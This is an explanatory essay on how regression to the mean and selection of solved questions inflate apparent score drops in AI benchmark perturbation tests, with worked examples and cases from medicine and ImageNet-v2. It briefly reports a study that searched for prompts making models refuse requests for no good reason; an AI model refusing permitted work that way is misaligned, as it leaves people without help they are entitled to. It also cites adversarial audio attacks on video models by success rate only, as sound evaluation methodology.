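# Regression to the mean and selection effects in before-and-after perturbation tests of AI models

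## What a before-and-after perturbation test measures, and where its noise comes from

A perturbation test checks how far an AI model's score on a benchmark depends on details that ought not to matter. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Researchers score the model on the original questions, change each question in a way that should preserve its answer or its difficulty, then score the model again and compare the scores. The change, called a perturbation, might be a new name for a character, a different number, a typing error, a reordered list of options or an irrelevant extra sentence.

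The score may fall because of the perturbation, but it can also fall when the perturbation has no effect, because of how the researchers picked the questions or results they compare. Telling these cases apart takes some statistics, most of it old and simple.

Researchers run such tests because they suspect that a high score may overstate what a model can do. Developers train models on text from the web, where benchmarks circulate, so a model may have memorised the answer to a question. Changing the numbers in the question makes that answer useless, but a model that can solve the problem should do about as well as before. A model may also rely on surface wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with typos, stray spaces, added context and paraphrases. It accepted a change as meaning-preserving if the change kept the expected answer the same and removed no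 information that the question needed. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same kind, with 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. In 341 pairs the characters' names changed, and in 336 the number format changed, so that "$5" became "5 dollars".

### Solve probability and the two sources of chance

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Each question has a solve probability, p, which is the chance that the model answers it correctly over repeated runs or over equally valid wordings. A single attempt, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the model always answers correctly (p = 1) or never does (p = 0), and it is largest at p = 0.5.

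Let μ be the mean of p over all the questions and σ² its variance. The total variance of single results then splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = σ² + mean of p(1 − p)

The first part reflects real differences in difficulty between questions, and the second is chance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two prompts. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for 79.7% of the problems. Nearly all the noise therefore comes from a minority of questions.

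Some of that noise comes from how a language model generates text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a less likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same question should give the same text every time.

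In practice, commercial model services often give different outputs for the same prompt, even when the model always picks the most likely token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers depends on which other requests it is processing at the same time (the batch). The difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. One different word can lead a long chain of reasoning to a different conclusion. The output does not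 change every time. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a single prompt gave the same text under four batch conditions and a different text, from the 58th token on, under a fifth.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 9 points on the competition problems of AIME'24 but only about 1 point on MATH500. AIME'24 has 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. Agents take many steps per task, which gives small differences more chances to grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Scores varied between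 identical runs even at temperature 0, and a gain of 3 points on a single run could be pure chance.

The other source of chance is the benchmark's choice of one wording for each question out of many that would have served equally well. Suppose a model at temperature 0 solves a problem under six of ten equally natural phrasings. If the benchmark contains one of those six, the model will get the question right on every run, and p will appear to be 1. Across the ten phrasings, p is still 0.6. Temperature 0 thus reduces the variation between runs but not the variation due to wording. Messing (2026) makes the related point in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that temperature 0 hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, because it yields a single answer even where the model's probabilities are widely spread.

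Incidental wording can have a sizable effect on a model's answers. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, paraphrased one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Messing, however, found that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. The models and benchmarks differ, but the findings are compatible, since many individual answers can change while gains and losses largely cancel out in overall accuracy.

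It is hard to say how much of this variation comes from wording alone. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance in correctness to perturbations for most of the open-weight models they tested, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They treat these figures as upper bounds because they ran each version only once, so the figures include run-to-run noise.

The effect of wording is random noise only if the original phrasing has no general advantage over its alternatives. In that case, the original phrasing helps a given model on some questions and hurts it on others, and these effects cancel out over a whole benchmark. If the model has memorised the original text, the original phrasing raises its score across the benchmark, and a perturbation test is meant to detect this advantage.

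Chance in the choice of questions matters less here. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question, from data noise, which arises because a benchmark uses one set of questions rather than another equally good set. A before-and-after test uses the same questions on both sides, so a hard or easy set affects both scores alike.

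### Regression to the mean

This kind of noise has little effect on an average over all the questions. It becomes a problem when someone uses a noisy result to choose which cases to measure again. Cases chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

The name "regression to the mean" goes back to Francis Galton, who in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the men's scale and averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". On average, the children were two-thirds as far from the average height as their mid-parent was, so parents three inches above average had children about two inches above it.

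Galton thought ancestry caused the regression. He argued that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average is that of the whole population, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution. But his own table also shows regression from sons to parents. The mid-parent of an unusually tall man deviates from the average only a third as much as the man does. (The fraction is smaller in this direction because a mid-parent averages two people, and averages vary less.) Inheritance cannot explain regression in this direction, because children do not affect their parents' heights. *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) concludes that the phenomenon belongs to statistics and not to genetics.

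Senn showed that regression to the mean occurs without any real effect by simulating the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 both times. He then kept only the 285 people whose first reading was high, as a clinic would, and their average fell by more than 2 units on the second reading. Other people had moved from normal to high, but a clinic that called back only those with high first readings would not have recorded this.

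The same error could have made a nationally known programme in Camden, New Jersey, look successful. A local coalition of healthcare providers sent nurses and social workers to patients with very frequent hospital stays. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Admissions among the programme's patients fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrolment to the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount among patients who got only usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the others were back in hospital. That comparison is uncertain enough to allow for a benefit of about six points, which is still far less than the before-and-after figures suggested. Finkelstein (2020), in *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?*,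 attributed the apparent improvement to regression to the mean, because the programme had enrolled people when their hospital use was exceptionally high.

Regression to the mean requires noise, meaning variation in the score that does not carry over to the next measurement, and selection of cases by that score. Extreme cases would be just as extreme the second time if there were no noise, and the average would not change if no cases were selected, as it did not for Senn's full thousand. Regression to the mean can occur even when no treatment, perturbation or other cause acts on the cases between the two measurements.

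Benchmark questions meet the first condition whenever the model's chance of answering some of them correctly is between 0 and 1. A correct answer is the higher of two possible scores, so picking the questions a model has just answered correctly is like picking tall parents.

### Breaks, repairs and an example benchmark

Since each question appears both before and after the change, every pair of results falls into one of four cells.

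| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | a: right both times | b: breaks |
| **Wrong before** | c: repairs | d: wrong both times |

With N questions, the score before is (a + b)/N and the score after is (a + c)/N. The questions in cell a count equally in both, so the drop is (b − c)/N. Only the discordant pairs (the b breaks and c repairs) affect the drop. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only these pairs.

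Published figures do not always cover both cells. *Fragile Reasoning* counts a "flip" only when the model was right on the original and wrong on the variant, so its flips are all breaks. Yang and colleagues count any changed answer, including a switch from one wrong option to another. The two flip rates are therefore not comparable, and neither gives the drop in score.

In an invented example, a model takes a benchmark of 1,000 questions. It always solves 500 of them, solves another 300 with probability 0.6 each, and never solves the remaining 200. Its expected score is 500 + 180 = 680 correct answers, or 68%. If the model takes the benchmark again with nothing changed, each of the 300 uncertain questions has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance of going from right to wrong, and the same chance of going from wrong to right.

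| Questions | p | Right both times | Breaks | Repairs | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 48 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| **1,000** | **mean 0.68** | **608** | **72** | **72** | **248** |

Both runs have an expected score of 68%, and on average 144 questions switch between right and wrong from one run to the other. A question with probability p of being answered correctly adds p(1 − p) to the expected number of breaks (right to wrong) and the same amount to the expected number of repairs (wrong to right). Breaks and repairs between two plain runs therefore balance on average, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. Actual runs vary around these values, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points.

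In this example μ is 0.68, σ² is 0.1456 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.072, so chance accounts for a third of the variance in single results. Zhou and colleagues found a median share of about a quarter, so the example is somewhat noisier than the typical model they measured, but within the range they observed. Over five runs, 72.6% of the invented benchmark's questions would give the same result every time, compared with 79.7% in their measurements.

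The probability of 0.6 can also be the share of equally good phrasings of a question that the model answers correctly. At temperature 0, rerunning the unchanged benchmark would then produce almost no breaks or repairs, except those caused by hardware. But if each question were replaced with an equally good phrasing, the expected count would again be 72 of each. A researcher who saw the identical reruns might conclude that the test had no noise and attribute all 72 breaks to the rephrasing.

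Over the full 1,000 questions, the 72 repairs offset the breaks, so this mistake would not produce a false drop. If researchers retest only the questions the model solved the first time, they count the breaks but not the repairs, and the score falls even though the change had no effect.

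## Choosing the items: the drop created by testing only solved questions

Researchers often perturb only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form, or perturb every question but count only those. The rationale for these solved-only designs is that a model cannot lose a question it never solved. The score before the change is 100% by construction, and every wrong answer afterwards counts as a loss. But both designs select questions by a noisy score, which introduces an error whose size depends on the model's probability of solving each question.

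### The size of the false drop

Suppose a model answers N questions twice and nothing relevant changes in between. Each question keeps its solve probability p, and luck on the first run does not carry over to the second. The model then solves a given question on the first run with probability p, and on both runs with probability p × p = p². If E[ ] stands for the mean over all questions, the model solves N·E[p] questions the first time on average, and N·E[p²] of them both times. Among the questions it solved on the first run, its expected accuracy on the second is

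E[p²] / E[p] = μ + σ²/μ

The right-hand side follows because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so E[p²] = μ² + σ². Subtracting this accuracy from the starting score of 1 gives the false drop:

1 − E[p²]/E[p] = E[p(1 − p)] / μ

The numerator is the part of the variance in single results that comes from chance. The false drop is therefore larger when answers are noisier, or when the overall score is lower at the same level of noise.

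In the example benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model solves 680 on the first run and 608 of those again on the second. Its accuracy on the selected questions falls from 100% to 89.4%, a drop of 10.6 points without any perturbation. The 680 include 180 of the 300 uncertain questions, and the model solves only 108 of those again. The model's average probability of solving the 680 questions was 89.4% on both runs, so the first-run score of 100% overstated it.

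The false drop is zero only if every p is 0 or 1. It cannot exceed 1 − μ, the model's overall error rate, because σ² cannot be negative and so the expected second score is at least μ. The drop reaches this limit when all questions have the same p. For example, a model with p = 0.68 on every question would fall from 100% to 68%. The limit can be used to check published results quickly. A model that scores 95% on the full benchmark can lose at most 5 points this way on average, while a model that scores 60% can lose up to 40.

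Questions that the model failed the first time show the opposite movement. Their expected accuracy rises from 0 to

E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − μ)

In the example, this is 0.072/0.32, or 22.5%. On the second run, the model solves 72 of the 320 questions it failed on the first and fails 72 of the questions it had solved.

In tests of self-correction, the gain among failed questions can be misleading. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, collected the GSM8K questions that a model got wrong on one run, showed the model its own wrong solution and asked for a revised answer. Four models gained 0.2 to 4.2 points in accuracy before a special training procedure, and 6.1 to 10.7 points after it. The models would also have answered some of these questions correctly on a second attempt without seeing the wrong solution. Without that baseline,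 it is unclear whether the trained models learned to correct errors or merely stopped following their earlier answer.

Testing only solved questions is equivalent to a medical trial admitting only patients whose symptom score exceeds a threshold. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* calls this truncated patient selection. In a solved-only design, the score has only two values, right and wrong.

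### What happens to a real effect

Now suppose the perturbation harms the model, lowering its chance of solving each of the 300 uncertain questions from 60% to 50%. The model's expected score on the whole benchmark falls from 68% to 65%, a true loss of 3 points. A researcher who retests only the 680 questions the model solved the first time would see it solve 500 + 90 = 590 of them again and report a drop of 13.2 points. The last column of the table shows a perturbation that helps the model.

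| | No effect | 60% questions fall to 50% | 60% questions rise to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 72 | 90 | 54 |
| Repairs | 72 | 60 | 84 |
| Score on all 1,000, before | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Score on all 1,000, after | 68.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Change on all 1,000 | 0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Solved-only score, after | 89.4% | 86.8% | 92.1% |
| Solved-only change | −10.6 | −13.2 | −7.9 |

If a perturbation raises the model's overall score by 3 points, a test using only the solved questions still shows a drop of 7.9 points. Such a test can't show an improvement, because the model's starting score on those questions is already the maximum.

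The false drop also distorts comparisons between models, because its size varies. Suppose a stronger model always solves 800 of the 1,000 questions, solves 100 with probability 0.6 and never solves the other 100. On average, it solves 860 and fails 24 of those on a second run, a false drop of 2.8 points, compared with 10.6 for the weaker model. Testing only solved questions would make the stronger model look nearly four times as robust, even if the perturbation affected neither model.

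### Why temperature 0 does not prevent it

At temperature 0, rerunning the solved questions with their original wording would show almost no drop. But a perturbation test changes the wording, and p can also be the share of equally good wordings that the model answers correctly. The original wording happened to work for 180 of the 300 uncertain questions. The new wording works for 108 of those 180, so the solved-only score falls by 10.6 points even though the model always gives the same answer to the same wording.

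The false drop reaches the full 10.6 points only if rewording a question amounts to a fresh draw. A light edit leaves most of the text unchanged, so the model will often succeed or fail for the same reason as before, and the false drop will be smaller. Measuring how much smaller requires a control with an equally light, harmless edit.

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 500 MMLU questions. They read its choice directly from the scores it assigned to the letters A to D, so no sampling was involved. The model got 399 questions right in their original form. Each of these had six published rewrites, with changes such as different sentence structure or added distracting material. The model got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites wrong (8.1%), and it got at least one rewrite wrong for 93 of the 399 questions (23%). The second percentage is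 much higher partly because each question had six chances to fail.

The model tended to fail rewrites of questions it had only narrowly answered correctly. Hu and colleagues measured the margin by which the correct letter's score beat the best wrong letter's on the original question. When they compared a rewrite the model failed with one it still answered correctly, the failed one had the smaller original margin about 87% of the time. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern, because a new wording can easily undo a narrow success. But a harmful perturbation would also undo narrow successes first, so the pattern is consistent with both explanations.

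The missing repairs could account for the whole 8.1% drop. The model scored 79.8% on the original questions, so testing only the ones it solved could create a false drop of up to 20.2 points. The 101 questions that the model first got wrong also had six rewrites each, 606 in all. If the model had answered 193 of these rewrites correctly, or 32%, the repairs would have cancelled the breaks and the average score would not have changed. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right. Hu and colleagues were studying why correct answers break, so they analyzed only the 399 questions the model first got right, and the 8.1% is not an estimate of how much rewriting lowers the score.

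Changes in meaning do not seem to explain the failures either. An AI-assisted audit of part of the data rejected three of the six kinds of rewrite because they might alter the task. The failure rate was 8.6% on rewrites that passed the audit and 7.4% on those it rejected. Hu and colleagues treat the audit's labels as preliminary.

Hu and colleagues avoid part of the selection problem in their main comparisons by comparing rewrites of the same question. For 92 of the 93 questions, some rewrites failed and others survived, which gave 625 pairs of one failing and one surviving rewrite. Both rewrites in a pair share the same original question, difficulty and lucky first answer, so these cannot explain why only one of them failed. They measured how far each rewrite moved the model's internal state from its state on the original, and how much the later layers enlarged that movement. Using both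 measurements together, they could identify the failing rewrite in 81% of pairs, compared with 62% when predicting from the type of rewrite alone.

These comparisons show which rewrites are riskier, but they cannot show that rewriting causes more failures than it fixes. Some selection also remains in the measurements, because every distance is measured from a successful original wording.

A follow-up experiment on ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, shows that many of the failures in a test of solved questions can come from questions the model solves inconsistently. Qwen3-32B solved 220 new questions in their original form and then failed 27 of their 621 rewrites. Hu and colleagues then showed the model the unaltered questions with the answer options in four different orders, and kept only those it solved in all four. They also removed questions that depend on option order. The two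 steps cut the set from 220 to 189, or by about one question in seven. Twelve of the 27 failures, almost half, were dropped because the model had missed the unaltered question in another order.

Among the remaining questions, 32 rewrites failed under at least one of the four option orders, but 28 of those failed under only one, and none failed under all four. A rewrite that made a question harder for the model should do so wherever the correct option appears. The result is consistent with each combination of wording and option order being a partly new draw, in which the model may get a borderline question right or wrong.

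### Solved-only scores in published work

Studies of adversarial attacks, in which researchers deliberately alter an input to make a model fail, often report an attack success rate. This is a solved-only score because it measures the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used it in *SOUNDBREAK* to test models that answer questions about videos. They trained an added sound to mislead the model and left the picture and the question unchanged. In their view, the definition ensures that the rate measures "genuine attack-induced failures" and is not inflated by the model's ordinary errors. It excludes questions that the model got wrong on the clean video, but it still includes those that the model got right and would have missed after a harmless change to the sound.

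The difference hardly matters for their strongest attack. VideoLLAMA2 scored 95.6% on clean videos from AVQA, a multiple-choice question set, so the false drop is at most 4.4 points. The attack succeeded 96% of the time and lowered the model's accuracy to 3.9%, a much larger fall than any selection effect could produce.

Small success rates are harder to interpret, because even a harmless sound would change some answers and produce a success rate above zero. Sounds trained on Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, had success rates of 2.0% to 2.3% on AVQA. Hussain and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly from one kind of audio to another. But these rates lie below the ceiling of 4.4%, so the sounds may not have transferred at all.

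A result from the middle of the range shows how leaving out repairs can overstate the harm. On Music-AVQA, VideoLLAMA2 answered 80.7% of 2,000 questions correctly on clean audio, or 1,614. A sound designed to draw its attention away from the picture had a success rate of 7.9%, which means it broke about 128 of those correct answers. Yet accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, or 60 questions, which implies that about 68 wrong answers became correct. The attack did some harm, but the number of broken answers was more than twice the net loss.

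This calculation requires both figures to come from the same questions and the same run, which is uncertain. The same attack's results on AVQA are inconsistent, because an 18.7% success rate would turn far more correct answers wrong than a 3.6-point accuracy loss allows, even if the model had corrected every answer it first got wrong.

The attacks trained on AVQA had success rates of 41.5% to 59.5% on a third dataset, AVSD, where the model described each video and another language model judged whether the description was correct. Chance affects descriptions more than it affects multiple-choice answers, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a description would be judged incorrect after a harmless change to the audio.

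An earlier benchmark, GSM-IC, also selected questions that had been solved, but by a looser criterion. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that at least one of the tested prompting methods had solved. They added irrelevant sentences to these problems and found that accuracy fell dramatically. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, had an accuracy of 95.0% on the unaltered problems, compared with 60.3% on a broader development set from GSM8K.

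Most of that gap probably reflects the removal of hard problems, which causes no false drop as long as the scores before and after come from the same 100 problems. Only luck in the selecting runs can cause one, and the rule "solved by at least one method" limits its effect. Suppose researchers ran the example benchmark three times and kept every question that the model solved at least once, 781 on average. The model would score 87.1% on these questions in any one of the selecting runs and 85.6% in a fresh run, a false drop of 1.5 points instead of 10.6. The drop is smaller because a question that the model failed in one run stays in the set if the model solved it in another, so it can still count as a repair.

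Shi and colleagues also divided each method's accuracy on the altered problems by its accuracy on the unaltered ones, so they did not assume a starting score of 100%. Their choice of problems therefore casts less doubt on the drop itself than on how far it applies to harder questions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this selection in a later benchmark, described in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They generated synthetic problems from symbolic graphs of the reasoning steps and inserted distracting material at controlled points. They too found that irrelevant context impaired both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

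### The case for testing only solved questions

The usual argument for testing only solved questions is that a perturbation cannot lower a model's score on a question it never solves. Including such questions dilutes a real effect and can make a weak model look robust, because few of its answers can change from right to wrong. Li and colleagues have a related reason for restricting most of their robustness tests to questions that a model has solved repeatedly. They want a failure to reflect the misleading material and not an inability to solve the problem.

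The impossible questions dilute the effect only modestly in the example benchmark. When accuracy on the 300 uncertain questions falls from 60% to 50%, the model loses 30 correct answers. This is a drop of 3.0 points over all 1,000 questions and 3.75 points over the 800 it can sometimes solve. Including the 200 impossible questions therefore lowers the measured drop by 0.75 points, while testing only solved questions inflates it by 10.6 points.

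The design also fails to separate questions the model can solve from those it cannot. Of the 320 questions the model got wrong on the first run, 120 are ones it solves 60% of the time. Discarding them as unsolvable removes every possible change from a wrong answer to a right one. Of the 680 it got right, 180 are also ones it solves 60% of the time, so it may fail one of these later even if the perturbation did not mislead it.

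Weak models have fewer points to lose, and researchers can adjust for this without selecting questions. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a robustness benchmark for AI agents, reports relative degradation, 100 × (C − P)/C, where C is the model's score on all the unaltered tasks and P is its score on all the perturbed ones. In the example this is 3/68, or 4.4%. If the perturbation has no effect, C and P have the same expected value, so no systematic drop appears. But the measure is noisy for weak models because it divides by a small number. A model that scores 10% and loses one percentage point by chance shows a degradation of 10%.

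Some tests need a solved question to start from. In one of their experiments, Li and colleagues took a correct solution written by the model, cut it off partway, replaced the next stretch with a plausible error and asked the model to continue. The proper baseline for such a test is the model's accuracy when it continues from the same partial solution without the error, which may be below 100%. Their untrained models reached only 12.4% to 14.7% with the error in place, so the choice of baseline could not overturn the finding, though it would matter in a test where accuracy fell from 100% to 90%.

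### Ways to avoid the false drop

The simplest remedy is to perturb every question and compare the overall scores before and after. Breaks and repairs then both count, and the expected difference is zero when the perturbation does nothing. This takes more computing time because it includes questions that the model almost never solves. Researchers can still report how often correct answers break, with the number of repairs alongside.

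If perturbing every question is too expensive, for example when experts must write each variant by hand, researchers can use one run to select questions and a second run to measure the baseline. In the example, they would pick the 680 questions that the model solved on the first run, then run the originals again. The model would score 89.4% on this second run and 86.8% on the perturbed versions. The difference, 2.6 points, is the true effect on the selected questions. It is slightly smaller than the 3.0 points for the whole benchmark because the selected set contains a smaller share of uncertain questions.

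The second run works because its luck doesn't affect which questions are selected. A solved-only test uses the same result to select a question and to set its starting score. If that result was lucky, the luck raises the starting score and enlarges the drop. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a medical statistics article, calls the general problem mathematical coupling. The starting value and the change share a measurement, which creates a correlation between them.

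Medical researchers have used a second untreated measurement to estimate how much of an apparent effect is due to regression to the mean. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* examines studies of drugs that prevent the airways from narrowing during exercise. Patients whose lung function fell most without the drug appeared to benefit most from it, a pattern that regression to the mean could produce. In four of the studies, 45 participants had taken the exercise test twice on a placebo. The same analysis of their two placebo tests gave a slope of −0.15, compared with −0.69 when the second test followed the drug. Regression to the mean therefore explained only a small part of the pattern.

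The same separation can protect a study that searches for failures. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for prompts that lead models to use a behaviour in the wrong context, such as refusing a request for no good reason. A prompt picked because it failed may have failed by chance, so the study took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times and sampled each rewording 100 times. In most searches, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly, so most of these failures were not accidents of a single sample or wording.

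At temperature 0, rerunning the same text would reproduce the first run's answers and leave the baseline at 100%. The baseline must therefore come from a neutral rewording of the selected questions, so that it varies in the same way as the perturbed version.

Another remedy is to select only questions that the model solves several times in a row. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends a similar step for pain trials, where repeated assessments before treatment give a better picture of a patient's usual symptoms. A question with solve probability p passes k runs with probability pᵏ, so the false drop that remains is

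E[pᵏ(1 − p)] / E[pᵏ]

| Selection rule | Questions kept | False drop | Added by a real fall from 60% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 correct | 680 | 10.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 3 of 3 correct | 565 | 4.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 4 of 4 correct | 539 | 2.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 of 5 correct | 523 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |

Repeated selection shrinks the false drop, but in this example it shrinks the real effect by the same proportion, because the perturbation harms only the uncertain questions and a stricter rule removes those first. An uncertain question fails 40% of the time without the perturbation and 50% of the time with it, so four-fifths of the reported drop is false in every row.

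Repeated selection does better when the perturbation harms questions that the model otherwise always solves, as it would if the model had memorised them. If the perturbation lowers accuracy on the 500 certain questions from 100% to 95% and leaves the others unchanged, the drop reported after one selecting run contains 3.7 real points and 10.6 false ones. When a question must be solved in all five of five selecting runs, the drop contains 4.8 real points and 1.8 false ones. Repeated selection is therefore useful for studying damage to questions the model always solves, but it tends to miss damage to those it solves only sometimes.

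Repeated runs also remove only chance that varies from run to run. Li and colleagues required four correct answers out of four at temperature 0.7, but always to the same wording of the question. This filters out most questions that a model solves by luck in sampling, but not those whose original wording happens to suit the model. If all the chance in the example benchmark came from wording, four runs of the original text would always agree, and the false drop under a new wording would still be 10.6 points, not the 2.9 in the table. Where wording matters, the selecting runs should use different but equivalent forms of the question, as Hu and colleagues did with their four option orders.

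Even a strict selection rule leaves some false drop, so a fresh baseline is still worthwhile after repeated selection. In the example with the fall from 60% to 50%, the 539 questions solved four times out of four would score 97.1% on a new unperturbed run and 96.4% after the perturbation. The correct effect for those questions is therefore 0.7 points, whereas assuming a starting score of 100% would give 3.6.

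## Selection made before the test: questions, models and prompts picked on noisy scores

Often, someone has picked the questions, model or prompt before the test begins, and the paper mentions this only in passing. This makes it harder to notice than the selection in a solved-only design, which happens during the test. If the choice rested on a noisy score, later measurements will still regress to the mean. The best-studied example comes from image recognition.

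### ImageNet-v2: matching on a noisy measure of difficulty

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish". For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs, and some suspected that the scores had come to overstate what the classifiers could do. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, by repeating the original procedure with 10,000 other photographs from Flickr. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, with the best classifier falling from 83% to 72%.

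Such a drop means little if the new images are harder, so Recht and colleagues tried to match the two sets on difficulty. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 images with a class name and asked them to select the images that belonged to that class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids included some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the old set too. They then chose new images for each class to match the old set's distribution of selection frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range.

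They also built two easier sets from the same pool of candidates.

| How the new images were picked | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images averaged 0.71, so the matched set looked slightly easier, yet accuracy on it was almost 12 points lower. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore doubted that years of tuning on the old test images had caused the drop, since recent classifiers would then have gained little on the new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in the annotation process.

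*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces the bias to noisy estimates of selection frequency, which is how often people in general would select an image. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of it. ImageNet's creators had already screened their images, so most had a high true selection frequency, whereas the new candidates came from a largely unscreened Flickr pool in which low values were common. If eight of ten annotators select an image from each source, the Flickr image's score is more likely to be too high, because each estimate regresses towards its pool's average and the Flickr pool had the lower average.

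Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. After ten flips each, about one fair coin in a thousand will have landed heads every time, just like the rigged coins. No analysis of those ten flips could tell it apart from a rigged coin, though flipping it ten more times would.

A simple model gives the size of the error. Let the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Let those in ImageNet follow the same distribution with α + 1 in place of α. If n annotators rate each image, the true selection frequencies of the matched set are a mixture:

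n/(n + α + β) × (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (the pool's distribution)

With α = β = 2, the pool averages 0.50 and ImageNet 0.60. After matching with ten annotators, the new set's observed average is 0.60 but its true average is 0.571. Using more annotators reduces the error, so the true average would be 0.591 with 40, but some error remains with any finite number.

### How the unexplained drop shrank

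Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new annotators rate each image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the matched images 80.7%, so the matched images, which had appeared to score 2 points higher, scored 4.5 points lower. Both averages were higher than before, perhaps because the researchers screened the annotators this time and changed the mix of images in each grid.

To rule out these changes as the cause, they also repeated the matching on the original annotations, using five annotators per image and holding out the rest. For the chosen images, the five annotators overstated the true selection frequency, as measured by the held-out annotators, by 2 to 3 points. Matching on five annotators instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause.

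The next step was to estimate how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. This adjusted accuracy is

∫ g(s) p₁(s) ds

where g(s) is a classifier's accuracy on new images with true selection frequency s, and p₁(s) is the density of original images at s. Neither function is directly observable, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the integral in three ways.

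The simplest method uses the observed frequencies from the 40 annotators in place of the true ones. This repeats the original mistake with less noise, so it corrects too little. Another method, the jackknife, recomputes the estimate with one annotator left out and uses the change to extrapolate to an unlimited number of annotators. The most detailed method models the noise directly. It treats the number of annotators who select an image as a binomial draw with probability s, describes the true frequencies with a mixture of three beta distributions, and fits g as a smooth curve.

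| Estimate | Gap left unexplained |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Observed frequencies, 40 annotators | 5.7 points |
| Jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Explicit model of the noise | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

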